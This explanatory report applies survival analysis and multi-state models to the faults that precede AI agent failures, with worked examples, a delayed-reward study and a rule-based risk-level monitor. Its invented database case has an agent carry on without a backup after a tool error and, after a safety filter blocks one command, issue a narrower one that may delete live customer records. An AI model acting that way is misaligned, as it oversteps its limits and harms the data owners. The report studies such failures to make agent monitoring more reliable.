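# Multi-state and survival models of the faults that precede AI system failures

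## Faults, failures and the time between them

Survival analysis is the statistical study of the time until an event, such as a death or the breakdown of a pump. Multi-state models extend it to subjects that pass through several conditions, such as a patient who relapses and then dies. Medical statisticians and reliability engineers have long used both. Researchers have recently begun to apply them to AI systems, especially agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses an action, carries it out through a software tool, and reads the result before choosing again. An agent that fails has often had a problem earlier in the same run, such as an error message from a tool or an action blocked by a safety filter. With these models, researchers can treat the earlier problem as a separate timed event and estimate how likely failure is before and after it, and how much time passes between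 the two. Most of the work on AI consists of preprints from 2025 and 2026, several by one or two people.

### One run

In an invented case, a user asks a coding agent to clear old test data out of a company database. At step 1 the agent lists the tables. At step 2 it calls the backup tool and gets an error because the backup service has timed out. The agent goes on without a backup. At step 5 it issues a command that would delete a whole table, and a filter blocks it. At step 6 the agent writes a narrower command, which the filter allows. The run may then complete, with only the test data deleted. It may stop early because the step budget runs out or the user halts it. Or it may fail because the narrower command also deletes live customer records and there is no backup.

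The filter resembles one in Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that reviews every tool call before it runs, but lets some risky actions through and blocks some harmless ones. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed* reports that three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, return the run to manual approval. So a block normally happens in the middle of a run and does not determine what happens next.

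The error message at step 2 at least announced the trouble. Much trouble does not. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected faults into the tools of six models over 1,920 trials. The agents treated the fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. (They also reported problems that did not exist in 26.8% of the trials that served as a baseline.)

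### What the words mean

Here, a fault is an abnormal condition inside a system that may or may not lead to failure. A failure is the event in which the system stops doing what it is required to do or does something it must not do. An intermediate event is an observable event that can come before a failure but is not itself a failure. Examples are a detected fault and a filter trigger, which occurs when a filter flags or blocks something. In the database run, the dead backup service is a fault, the error message and the block are intermediate events, and the loss of the customer records is the failure. A fault can go unnoticed, and a filter can also trigger when there is no fault.

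Sources in this field order the terms fault, error and failure differently. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, the standard reference on dependable computing, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues say that a fault causes an error, which is a deviation in the system's state. The error may reach the outside as a failure, but many errors never do. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, follows the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error comes first and a fault is its manifestation in the software. She warns that the terms vary in meaning across standards. In Electropedia's *fault* (2015), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, a fault is an inability to perform that results from a failure. But in Electropedia's *fault* (2017), in another part of the same vocabulary,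 a fault could lead to an error.

This report's usage is closest to that of IEC 61508, a standard for the functional safety of electronic systems. The OPC Foundation, an industrial-automation body, reproduces the standard's definitions of fault and failure. A fault is an "abnormal condition" that may reduce a unit's ability to do its job. Failure includes operation "in any way other than as required", which matters for agents because an agent can run smoothly while doing something forbidden. The word "error" is best used only for error messages.

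*Characterizing the Identity of Model-based Safety Assessment* (Sun, Gautham and colleagues, 2022) separates the mechanism that causes a fault from the mechanism by which the fault has its effect. The two need not have the same causes. For example, an unreliable network may explain why backups time out, while the agent's tendency to continue after errors explains why a time-out leads to lost data. A model that gives only one number for "risk of failure" can't distinguish these mechanisms.

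### What a failure rate leaves out

Benchmarks usually report the share of runs that succeed. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, object that such averages measure capability, whereas reliability means dependable operation over a stated period. Suppose two agents have the same score because each fails in 40% of its runs, but one fails within the first three steps and the other after step fifty. A reviewer who checks every ten steps would be too late to prevent the first agent's failures but might prevent many of the second's.

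The evidence so far suggests that agents go wrong early in a run. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,794 hand-annotated runs of coding agents, with over 63,000 steps in total. Failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until recovery was no longer possible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the 88 that came from the public Who&When collection, the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. A language model annotated the runs, with no human check on agreement, so the exact figures deserve some caution. However, in 59% of runs the model placed the fault's origin within one step of the step that human labellers had called decisive, and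 where the two differed, the model's step was usually earlier.

The share of failed runs also leaves out what happened before the failure. Wang and colleagues noticed that many runs in one part of Who&When crashed after the model provider's content filter rejected a call by the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. A plain text search, which does not depend on anyone's annotation, found this in 26 of 58 runs. In 25 of them, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The collection's labels attribute the failure to an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25, so a comparison of agents based on these labels would partly reflect filter crashes.

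Success rates on short and long tasks are not enough to show how an agent's risk of failure per unit of time changes during a task. Several analysts have inferred from such rates that the risk falls, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), a single-author preprint, shows that the inference does not hold. If half of all tasks carry a 2% chance of failure at every step and the other half 20%, the average chance at step 1 is 11%. By step 11 most runs on the hard tasks have failed, so the remaining runs are mainly on easy tasks and the average is about 4%, although the risk has not changed in any single run. Zhao proves that a common form of the success curve is compatible with a risk that falls, stays level or rises within a task. Repeated runs of the same task can narrow this down, but only under certain assumptions. One of these, that a long task behaves like a short one continued,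 cannot be tested with such data. The direct remedy is to record the step at which each event occurs.

### Ten runs, worked by hand

The table lists ten invented runs with a limit of eight steps. A dash means that no fault occurred while the run was under observation.

| Run | Fault begins at step | Last step observed | How observation ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | failure |
| B | – | 4 | log cut off |
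| C | 1 | 5 | failure |
| D | – | 5 | failure |
| E | 3 | 6 | task completed |
| F | – | 6 | task completed |
| G | 4 | 8 | failure |
| H | – | 8 | step limit |
| I | – | 8 | step limit |
| J | 5 | 8 | step limit |

The hazard at a given step is the chance that a run fails at that step, provided it has not failed before. To estimate it, divide the failures at that step by the number of runs that could have failed then. Those runs form the risk set. At steps 1 and 2 all ten runs are in the risk set and none fails, so the hazard is zero. At step 3 run A fails, one out of ten, and the hazard is 0.10. Run B drops out of sight after step 4, which leaves eight runs at step 5. Two of them fail, for a hazard of 0.25. Six runs reach step 6 and none fails, but two complete their tasks. At step 8 one of the remaining four fails, and the hazard is again 0.25. (It rests on a single failure. Nobody should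 draw conclusions about a real agent from ten runs.)

The survival function S(t) is the probability that a run has not failed by the end of step t. A run gets through step 5 only if it gets through each step up to step 5, so the probabilities multiply:

S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

where h₁ is the hazard at step 1, and so on. With the estimated hazards put in, the result is the Kaplan-Meier curve. Here it stays at 1 through step 2, drops to 0.90 at step 3, to 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675 at step 5, and to about 0.51 at step 8. If the hazard were the same at every step, the formula would reduce to a simple power, and even a 1% hazard would bring survival below one half by step 69, as Wang and colleagues point out.

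Run B and the three runs at the step limit are censored, meaning that observation ended before the event of interest happened. A censored run stays in the risk set only while it is being observed. It would be wrong to count run B as a success, since it may have failed at step 5 without being logged. The method assumes that the cut-off is unrelated to the risk of the event. If logs tend to break when an agent is damaging the machine it runs on, the estimated survival curve will be too high.

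Exposure is the amount of operation during which events are counted. The ten runs total 61 steps and four failures, or about 0.066 failures per step. This rate is a fair summary only when the hazard is roughly constant, which it isn't in the table, but it is still far better than a bare count. Pan and colleagues list miles, task-hours and tool calls as possible units of exposure for AI systems, and complain that operators rarely record any of them, so published incident counts are not rates.

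Researchers already use these methods to study agents. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) defines the event as the first step at which an agent makes a claim that ends the episode, and censors agents that have made no such claim by step 20. It compares models by their Kaplan-Meier curves and also fits a regression for the hazard at each step.

Completion is a competing event, one that prevents the event of interest. Run E finished its task at step 6, so it cannot fail at step 7, whether or not anyone is observing it. The difference between completion and censoring doesn't affect the hazard, since either way the run leaves the risk set, but it matters a good deal for the probability of failure. One minus the Kaplan-Meier value at step 8 is 0.49, which is the chance of failure by then if runs never completed and instead stayed at risk. The cumulative incidence, the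 probability that a run has actually failed by a given step, weights each hazard by the chance that the run is still going. That chance is 1 before step 3, 0.90 before step 5, and 0.675 × 4/6 = 0.45 before step 8, because two of the six runs left at step 6 complete. The cumulative incidence at step 8 is therefore 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.25 + 0.45 × 0.25, or about 0.44. The raw share of failed runs is 0.40, which is too low because it treats run B as safe. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) observes that earlier hazard studies of agents modelled only one way for a run to end, and that adding others is a small extension.

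### Three states

The calculation so far has not used the second column of the table. A model that uses it puts each run in exactly one of three states at any moment: normal, faulted or failed. Every run starts in normal. It can move from normal to faulted, from faulted to failed, or straight from normal to failed if it breaks down with no fault beforehand. No run leaves failed, so failed is called an absorbing state. In the table, five runs move from normal to faulted (A, C, E, G and J), three of these go on to failed (A, C and G), and run D goes directly from normal to failed. Completion can be added as a fourth state, also absorbing, which runs can enter from normal or faulted.

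Medical statisticians call the three-box version the illness-death model, with healthy, ill and dead in place of normal, faulted and failed. *An Overview and Recent Developments in the Analysis of Multistate Processes* (Gorfine, Cook and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a trial of 929 colon cancer patients. The cancer returned in 468 of them and 452 died, 414 after a recurrence and 38 without one. A single death rate would combine these two groups. The review also draws a variant with separate boxes for death after a recurrence and death without one, which makes it easy to see what share of the deaths came by each route. Splitting the failed box in the same way would separate run D from runs A, C and G.

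Each arrow has its own hazard, estimated from the runs in the box where the arrow starts. Sun and colleagues' two mechanisms correspond to the hazard of entering the faulted state and the hazard of failing from it. An engineer may be able to lower one without changing the other.

Agents also recover. The backup service comes back, or the agent notices the wrong value and fetches the right one. An arrow from faulted back to normal covers this, and gives what Gorfine and colleagues call the reversible illness-death model, suited to lung disease whose symptoms come and go. (Run E may have recovered before it completed its task. The table records only when a fault began, so there is no way to know.)

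Wang and colleagues give a small example in which runs cannot go directly from normal to failed. At each step, a normal run develops a fault with probability 0.03, and a faulted run fails with probability 0.05. If faulted runs never recover, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% do. The numbers are illustrative, but the size of the difference shows why recovery deserves attention.

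How often real agents recover is much less clear. In the 95 failed runs, no agent's response fully removed the fault, but the sample excluded any runs that a recovery had saved, because it contained only failures. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, in which the experimenter introduced the faults, reports a less bleak result. Two fault-free runs agreed 63.3% of the time, and compared with that baseline, only one kind of fault, a missing tool, clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9%.

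## Treating a fault as a state, with a hazard for each transition

An operator with a few thousand finished runs might want to know whether a filter trigger is a bad sign. Sorting the runs by whether they ever had a trigger, then comparing how long the two groups lasted, can give a badly wrong answer even when triggers have no effect.

### Why flagged runs seem to last longer

Suppose that at each step, a run that has not yet had a trigger has a 0.10 chance of getting one and a 0.05 chance of failing. The two never happen in the same step, so the chance of neither is 0.85. A trigger does not change the chance of failure, which stays at 0.05 per step. The operator follows every run until it fails.

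An event with chance p per step takes 1/p steps to arrive on average. Until one of them happens, each step has a 0.10 chance of a trigger and a 0.05 chance of failure, so the first event arrives after 1/0.15 = 6.7 steps on average. That average is the same whichever event comes first, because a trigger is twice as likely as a failure at every step. Runs that fail without a trigger therefore last 6.7 steps on average. Runs with a trigger take 6.7 steps to reach it and another 1/0.05 = 20 steps to fail, which makes 26.7. Because runs with a trigger last four times as long, the trigger looks strongly protective, even though the chance of failure per step is the same before and after it.

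A run counts as flagged only if it survives until its trigger. A run that fails at step 2 has had little chance to reach one, so it usually ends up in the unflagged group. Epidemiologists call the resulting error immortal-time bias. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* (Yang, Burgess and Schooling, 2025) defines immortal time as a period of follow-up in which the outcome cannot occur by design. Its example is a study of whether winning a Nobel Prize prolongs life. If follow-up starts on the day a scientist publishes the discovery, the winners cannot die before the award, because they would then not be winners, while scientists in the comparison group can die at any time. Researchers have known about the bias since the 1970s, but it still appears regularly in published work.

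Yang and colleagues explain why dropping the immortal steps isn't enough to repair the comparison. If we count flagged runs from their trigger and the others from their start, the flagged runs in the invented data last 20 steps and the others still last 6.7. The second group still contains only runs that failed before any trigger could occur.

The solution is to classify each step rather than the whole run. Every run starts in the unflagged state and moves to the flagged state if its trigger occurs, and each step counts towards the state the run is in at the time. For 3,000 runs, of which about 2,000 get a trigger, the two ways of counting compare as follows.

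| What is counted | Steps | Failures | Failures per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps of runs ever flagged | 53,333 | 2,000 | 0.0375 |
| All steps of runs never flagged | 6,667 | 1,000 | 0.15 |
| Steps after a trigger | 40,000 | 2,000 | 0.05 |
| Steps up to the trigger, or to failure without one | 20,000 | 1,000 | 0.05 |

The last two rows recover the true rate of 0.05 in both states, partly because the rate in the example never changes. Steps after a trigger come later in a run than steps before it, so if the hazard falls as a run goes on, the flagged steps will look safe merely because they are late. Rea, Morabito and colleagues (2024) measured this error by simulation in *The hazard of using the Poisson model to cope with immortal time*. The true ratio of the event rate with exposure to the rate without it was 0.75. The method of one constant rate per state gave 0.51 when the hazard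 fell moderately over time and 0.22 when it fell steeply. When the hazard rose, the method could make a protective exposure look harmful, with a ratio of 1.61 in one setting. In data on births in Lombardy, it linked antibiotics in late pregnancy to a 73% higher risk that the baby would be small for its gestational age, but a model that compared women at the same point in time showed no such link.

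So we have to compare flagged and unflagged runs at the same step, or within short intervals over which the hazard is roughly constant. A cruder alternative is to choose a landmark, say step 10, discard the runs that have already ended, and group the rest by whether they have had a trigger by then. In the invented example, both groups then last another 20 steps on average. Yang and colleagues warn that if triggers affect failure, keeping only the runs that survive to the landmark introduces a selection bias of its own.

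Correct counting doesn't establish that a trigger causes or prevents anything. Flagged runs may differ from other runs in unmeasured ways, which statisticians call frailty. A trigger is also an internal covariate, a measurement that the run itself generates.

### Three hazards

In the three-state model, number the states 0 for normal, 1 for faulted and 2 for failed. If there is no recovery and the runs do not complete, there are three possible moves, and each has a transition-specific hazard:

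h₀₁(t) = chance that a run in normal just before step t becomes faulted at step t

h₀₂(t) = chance that a run in normal just before step t fails at step t

h₁₂(t) = chance that a run in faulted just before step t fails at step t

The first two share a risk set, the runs that are still normal. The third's risk set starts empty and gains a run whenever a fault begins. When time is continuous, the hazard is a rate, written λ₀₁(t) and so on. It is the chance of the move in a very short interval divided by the interval's length.

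If the chance of each transition depends only on a run's current state, the probability of the run's history is a product of one factor per step, as Gasbarra, Kubjas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Discrete-time, discrete-state multistate Markov models from the perspective of algebraic statistics*. Suppose that at each step a normal run has a 0.10 chance of becoming faulted and a 0.01 chance of failing, while a faulted run has a 0.20 chance of failing. The chance of staying in the same state is then 0.89 for a normal run and 0.80 for a faulted one. The probability that a run is normal for two steps, develops a fault at step 3, stays faulted at step 4 and fails at step 5 is 0.89 × 0.89 × 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.20, or about 0.013.

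There are many such histories, and nobody needs to list them. It is enough to carry the share of runs in each state forward from one step to the next:

normal(t) = 0.89 × normal(t−1)

faulted(t) = 0.10 × normal(t−1) + 0.80 × faulted(t−1)

failed(t) = failed(t−1) + 0.01 × normal(t−1) + 0.20 × faulted(t−1)

All runs begin in the normal state. After step 1, 89% are normal, 10% are faulted and 1% have failed. After step 2, the shares are 79.2%, 16.9% and 3.9%. By step 10, 31.2% are still normal, 22.7% are faulted and 46.1% have failed. Of all runs, only 6.3% failed directly from normal, while 39.8% failed after a fault.

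The table compares preventing faults with containing them. It gives the shares at step 10 when one of the two hazards is halved.

| Change | Failed | of which directly | of which after a fault | Still faulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.063 | 0.398 | 0.227 |
| Fault onset halved, to 0.05 | 0.307 | 0.077 | 0.230 | 0.154 |
| Progression to failure halved, to 0.10 | 0.320 | 0.063 | 0.257 | 0.369 |

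Preventing faults leads to slightly fewer failures by step 10 than slowing their progression, 0.307 against 0.320, but neither change halves the number of failures. With fewer faults, more runs stay in the normal state, where they can still fail directly, so direct failures rise from 0.063 to 0.077. Slower progression leaves 0.369 of all runs in the faulted state at step 10, and many of these will fail soon afterwards. The ranking therefore depends on the horizon. Slower progression gives marginally fewer failures up to step 5, and prevention gives fewer from step 6 onwards. An agent with short tasks might gain as much from containing faults as from preventing them, particularly if containment is cheaper to build.

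Comparing finished runs by whether they ever had a fault is misleading here too, and the error would be hard to notice. In this example, a fault multiplies the hazard of failure by twenty, from 0.01 to 0.20. Yet runs that have a fault before they fail last 1/0.11 + 1/0.20 = 14.1 steps on average, while runs that fail without one last 1/0.11 = 9.1, so the comparison would make faults appear to prolong runs.

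### Estimating the hazards from records

In practice the chances are unknown and have to be estimated from data. The ten invented runs in the earlier table can illustrate this, with completion now treated as a fourth state. The estimate at each step uses only the runs in the relevant state when the step begins. The last four columns give the estimated share of runs in each state after the step.

| Step | Normal at start | Faulted at start | What happens | Normal | Faulted | Failed | Completed |
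|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | C develops a fault | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | A develops a fault | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | E develops a fault; A fails | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | G develops a fault; B's log then ends | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | J develops a fault; C and D fail | 0.360 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | E and F complete | 0.240 | 0.213 | 0.320 | 0.227 |
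| 7 | 2 | 2 | nothing | 0.240 | 0.213 | 0.320 | 0.227 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | G fails | 0.240 | 0.107 | 0.427 | 0.227 |

At step 5, one of the five normal runs develops a fault and another fails directly, so both hazards out of normal are 1/5. One of the three faulted runs fails, so the hazard of progression is 1/3. These single-step estimates vary a lot, and the Nelson-Aalen estimator smooths them by summing them over time. For fault onset, the sum is 1/10 after the first step, 1/10 + 1/9 after the second, and 0.68 after the fifth, then stays level because no more faults begin. For progression, it reaches 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/2 = 1.33 at step 8.

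The sum can exceed 1 because it is a cumulative hazard, not a probability. Its slope estimates the hazard, which is high where the curve is steep. The first jumps need careful interpretation because the risk set may be tiny. The 1/2 at step 3, for example, comes from two faulted runs, one of which failed. Gorfine and colleagues meet the same problem in their colon cancer data. Among patients with an early recurrence, those on one treatment seem to die at a high rate in their first six months in the trial. They suggest that the rise may be an artefact, since few patients had yet had a recurrence.

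The Aalen-Johansen estimator turns the hazards into probabilities. It does what the three equations in the worked example did, except that it puts in the estimated hazards of each step in place of fixed chances. Before step 5 the shares are 0.60 normal, 0.30 faulted and 0.10 failed. One fifth of the normal share, 0.12, moves to faulted and another 0.12 moves to failed. One third of the faulted share, 0.10, moves to failed as well. This leaves 0.36 normal, 0.32 faulted and 0.32 failed. In matrix form, the estimate is a product over the steps,

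P(0, t) = (I + A₁) × (I + A₂) × … × (I + Aₜ)

where I is the identity matrix and each A holds the estimated hazards of one step, with negative entries on the diagonal so that every row adds up to zero. The top row of the product contains the probabilities for a run that starts in normal. If the only states are running and failed, the calculation reduces to the Kaplan-Meier curve.

By step 8 the estimated probability of failure is 0.427, of which 0.12 is direct failure. The calculation without a faulted state gave about 0.44 for the same ten runs. The estimates differ because run B's log broke off after step 4. The simpler method estimates what happened to B afterwards from all the surviving runs. The three-state method makes better use of the log by using only the normal runs, since B was normal when last observed.

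### The Markov assumption and the choice of clock

In the worked example, a faulted run had a 0.20 chance of failing at the next step, whether its fault was one step old or eight. This follows from the Markov assumption that the next transition depends on the present state, and possibly on the time since the start, but not on the path that led there. The assumption is doubtful for agents, because a wrong value that an agent has just read may cause damage at the next tool call, or it may sit in a file until the agent needs it much later.

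The Aalen-Johansen estimator is derived under the Markov assumption, but its estimates of the share of runs in each state remain valid without it as long as censoring is unrelated to the process, according to Gorfine and colleagues and *Aalen-Johansen as an augmented IPCW estimator* (2026). In practical terms, according to *Calibration plots for multistate risk predictions models* (2023), all subjects must start in the same state, and the analyst must want only probabilities that start from there. Runs of an agent normally do start in the same state.

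For forecasts from the middle of a run, the ordinary estimator needs the Markov assumption. Suppose a monitor reports a fault at step 3 and the operator wants the probability of failure by step 8. In the ten runs, the ordinary estimator gives 0.56. It uses runs G and J, whose faults began at steps 4 and 5, as though they were interchangeable with runs already faulted at step 3. *Estimating state occupation and transition probabilities in non-Markov multi-state models* (2020) discusses a landmark version, which keeps only the runs that are in the faulted state after step 3 and restarts the calculation with them. These are C, which fails, and E, which completes, so the estimate is 0.50. The landmark version doesn't need the Markov assumption, but it discards data, and two runs are far too few for a useful estimate.

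The other response is to model the dependence on the past, usually by changing the clock. *Cost-effectiveness Analysis in R Using a Multi-state Modeling Survival Analysis Framework* describes the clock-forward approach as one in which time always runs from the initial state. The clock-reset approach sets time back to zero whenever the subject enters a new state, which gives a semi-Markov model. If a fault began at step s, its hazard of progression at step t is h₁₂(t) under the clock-forward approach and h₁₂(t − s) under the clock-reset approach.

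The choice of clock can change the pattern of failures. If time is counted from the start of the run, failures after a fault occur at steps 3, 5 and 8, with no obvious pattern. If it is counted from the onset of the fault, one of the five runs at risk fails at one step, none fails at two or three steps, and both runs that are still faulted at four steps fail then. With a realistic number of runs, an operator could use such a pattern to judge how long there is to intervene.

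Xu and Mansmann (2026), in *Estimating Treatment Effects in Complex Disease Dynamics*, a preprint on leukaemia, show by derivation and simulation that models with a single clock can give systematically biased estimates of a treatment's effect, even though such models are a standard remedy for immortal-time bias. The hazard of death often surges after a stem cell transplant and then declines. When time is measured from the start of the study, the surge comes at a different point for each patient, and one common curve cannot represent it. So a correct switch from unflagged to flagged at the moment of the trigger is necessary but may not be sufficient.

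Different transitions can also use different clocks. *Exploring different research questions via complex multi-state models*, which deals with antidepressant prescriptions among women with breast cancer, suggests time since the start of follow-up for transitions to death and time since entering the current state for transitions on and off medication. An agent's chance of running out of context or budget presumably grows with the length of the whole run, while the damage from a stale file may depend on how many steps ago the agent read it. Broomfield, Weibull and Crowther (2021), in *Assessing and relaxing the Markov assumption in the illness-death model*, let several clocks affect the same hazard.

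A simple check on the Markov assumption is to add the step at which the fault began as a covariate in the regression for progression. If it clearly affects the hazard, given the current step, then the hazard depends on the fault's history and the assumption fails. Xu and Mansmann include a model of this kind, in which the clock restarts after an intermediate event and the time of that event also has a lasting effect. The check has little power when there are few failures, so a negative result from a small log is only weak evidence that the assumption holds.

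### Regression and the layout of the data

Operators usually want to know what raises or lowers each hazard: the model, the prompt, the type of tool, the length of the context. The most common form is the proportional hazards model,

λₖₗ(t | x) = λₖₗ(t) × exp(βₖₗ x)

Here k and l are the states at either end of the arrow, x is a characteristic of the run, and λₖₗ(t) is the baseline hazard, which may vary freely over time. The factor exp(βₖₗ) is the hazard ratio. The name comes from the assumption that this ratio is the same at all times, which is a strong one. For steps, the corresponding form is a logistic regression,

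log[hₖₗ(t) / (1 − hₖₗ(t))] = αₖₗ(t) + βₖₗ x

in which exp(βₖₗ) is an odds ratio. When the chance per step is small, the odds ratio and the ratio of the chances are nearly the same.

Each transition has its own coefficient, so a single measure can lower the hazard of one transition and raise that of another. Gorfine and colleagues find something like this in the colon cancer trial. Patients on the drug combination had a hazard of recurrence 0.60 times that of the controls, but their hazard of death after a recurrence was 1.27 times as high (p = 0.037). There was no clear difference in the hazard of death without a recurrence. The drugs may harm patients who relapse, or they may prevent the milder recurrences, so that the patients who relapsed anyway already had worse cancers. Gorfine and colleagues caution that comparing only patients who have had a recurrence is open to this kind of bias.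 An agent developer would face the same ambiguity if a new input check reduced the number of faults but the remaining faults were more dangerous.

A simpler model treats the fault as a yes-or-no covariate that switches on during the run. *Discrimination performance in illness-death models with interval-censored disease data* (Spreafico, Rueten-Budde and colleagues, 2026) explains how this model relates to the three-state model. The baseline is the hazard of direct failure, λ₀₂(t), and the hazard after a fault is that baseline multiplied by a constant, so both hazards must have the same shape on the same time scale. The model can be used to test whether a fault is associated with a higher hazard of failure. But it leaves out the hazard of fault onset, λ₀₁(t), so it can't be used to predict what would happen if faults were half as common.

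To fit the full model, the analyst stacks the data so that each row covers one stretch of a run, in one state, at risk of one transition. Four of the ten runs look like this, with the moves to completion left out for brevity:

| Run | Start | Stop | Transition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | normal to faulted | 1 |
| A | 0 | 2 | normal to failed | 0 |
| A | 2 | 3 | faulted to failed | 1 |
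| B | 0 | 4 | normal to faulted | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 | normal to failed | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | normal to faulted | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | normal to failed | 1 |
| E | 0 | 3 | normal to faulted | 1 |
| E | 0 | 3 | normal to failed | 0 |
| E | 3 | 6 | faulted to failed | 0 |

Status is 1 if the transition in that row took place at the stop time and 0 otherwise. Run A is at risk of two transitions until step 2, so it has two rows for that period and a third for its time in the faulted state. Run E has a 0 in its last row because it completed the task, and run B has zeros because its log ended. An agent that recovered and then developed another fault would have more rows. *Reduction techniques for survival analysis* uses an extra column to number such repeated episodes.

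The start column excludes immortal time. Run E's row for failure after a fault begins at 3, so the first three steps, which it spent in the normal state, are not counted as faulted steps that it survived. According to *Analysis of time-to-event for observational studies* (2020), a guidance paper for medical researchers, mistakes in coding covariates that change during follow-up are among the most common sources of immortal-time bias. In an agent log, the typical mistake would be to fill in a "flagged" column at the end of the run and then copy the value to every step.

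According to the same guidance, the hazard of each transition can be estimated separately because the likelihood of the whole data set, which the fitting maximises, splits into one factor per transition. *Worklife expectancy in a cohort of Danish employees aged 55–65 years* points out that a single regression on the stacked rows, stratified by transition, gives the same estimates as separate regressions. But the probability of failure depends on all the transitions together, including the one to completion, so a covariate that has no effect on the hazard of failure can still change how many runs fail.

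Analysts with a machine-learning background don't need special software for this. In *A General Machine Learning Framework for Survival Analysis*, Bender, Rügamer and colleagues (2020) cut each row further into short intervals, treat the hazard within each interval as constant, and fit a Poisson regression with the time at risk as the exposure. The Poisson likelihood is used only for computation, so the failures themselves need not follow a Poisson distribution. Any algorithm that can optimise this likelihood can be used, including boosted trees and neural networks. Because the transition is one of the input features, the algorithm can also learn effects that several transitions share, which helps when failures are rare. For conventional models, the R package *mstate* covers the steps from data preparation to estimation, and Gorfine and colleagues note that it includes tests of the Markov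 assumption.

### The delayed-reward study

Of the studies discussed here, *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* has the largest data set on AI agents, with 84,540 runs. It has only one type of event, so it uses the regression above with a single transition. The task imitates the marshmallow test from child psychology. At each of 20 steps, the agent either waits or claims a reward of 1, which ends the run and counts as the event. If it waits to the end, it gets 2. Eight models did the task under 64 combinations of conditions, which varied the persona in the prompt, whether the agent saw what other agents did, and whether using a self-questioning tool was required or optional.

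The agent claimed early in 14,025 runs. The paper reports this as 17.6%, but its counts give 16.6%. The hazard was highest at the first step, when about 6% of runs ended, and was low for most of the rest of the run. The pattern differed between models. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a nearly flat hazard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite claimed mostly at the beginning, and Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second period of claims late in the run.

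The persona made by far the largest difference. Telling the agent that it was a child multiplied the odds of a claim at any given step by 8.65 compared with an adult persona. If an adult persona had a 1% chance of claiming at some step, the child persona would have about an 8% chance. A senior persona multiplied the odds by 5.6. Requiring the agent to question itself raised the odds by 10%, and seeing other agents' choices had no detectable effect.

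These odds ratios come from one regression for all eight models. It allows each model its own level of risk but assumes that risk changes over the 20 steps in the same way for all of them. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the three shapes in the survival curves, so the ratios are best read as averages over quite different agents. Several of the models are long superseded, and an agent told to act like a child may be following its instructions when it takes the marshmallow. The study is therefore more useful as a demonstration of the method than as evidence about failures in use.

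The design avoids immortal time bias because the experimenters set every condition before the first step, so no run had to survive in order to belong to a group. The same data could easily produce the bias if they were grouped by tool use. In half of the conditions, the agent decided whether to use the self-questioning tool, and an agent that waited for 20 steps had 20 chances to use it. Comparing runs that ever used the tool with runs that never did would therefore favour the tool, for the reason given at the start of this section. To avoid this, the analysis would have to treat first use as a state that a run enters at the step where it happens.

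The agents' written reasoning could also serve as an intermediate state. Among the runs that ended in a claim, the stated reasons shifted from impulse for early claims towards fatigue and weighing of costs for later ones. But the paper classifies only the reasoning just before a claim. Testing whether talk of fatigue raises the hazard of a claim at the next step would also require the reasoning from steps where the agent kept waiting.

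## Risk states learned from the logs of AI agents

The delayed-reward study had one type of event and no intermediate states. To fit a multi-state model to ordinary agent logs, researchers must first decide which conditions count as states and how to recognise them at each step. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, preprint, March 2026) uses fixed rules to assign each step of a run one of five risk levels. It then estimates how runs move between the levels and uses the estimates to warn of a violation several steps ahead.

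### Five risk levels

The aim is to catch failures that no single action reveals. An agent may read a confidential file, summarize it and email the summary to a client. A filter that checks each action separately might allow all three, even though together they can leak data.

The method therefore tracks three things. Data exposure is the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, on a scale of none, public, internal, sensitive and credentials. Tool power is the strongest capability it has used so far: reading, writing files, running code or using the network. Reversibility is how far anyone could undo the latest action: fully, partly or not at all. Twelve rules sort the 60 possible combinations into five levels. The table condenses the rules, and a run gets the highest level whose condition it meets.

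| Level | Condition |
|---|---|
| Violated | sensitive data or credentials, with network use and an irreversible action |
| Critical | credentials with code execution or network use; sensitive data with network use |
| Elevated | credentials; sensitive data with code execution; sensitive data with file writing and an irreversible action |
| Mild | sensitive data; internal data with any tool beyond reading |
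| Safe | everything else |

Data exposure and tool power never fall during a run, but reversibility can change in either direction. The rules therefore allow a run to move from "elevated" back to "mild", although the estimated transitions include no such move. Dhodapkar and Pishori treat "violated" as an absorbing state, which a run cannot leave, because actions such as sending an email cannot be undone.

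### The risk within five steps

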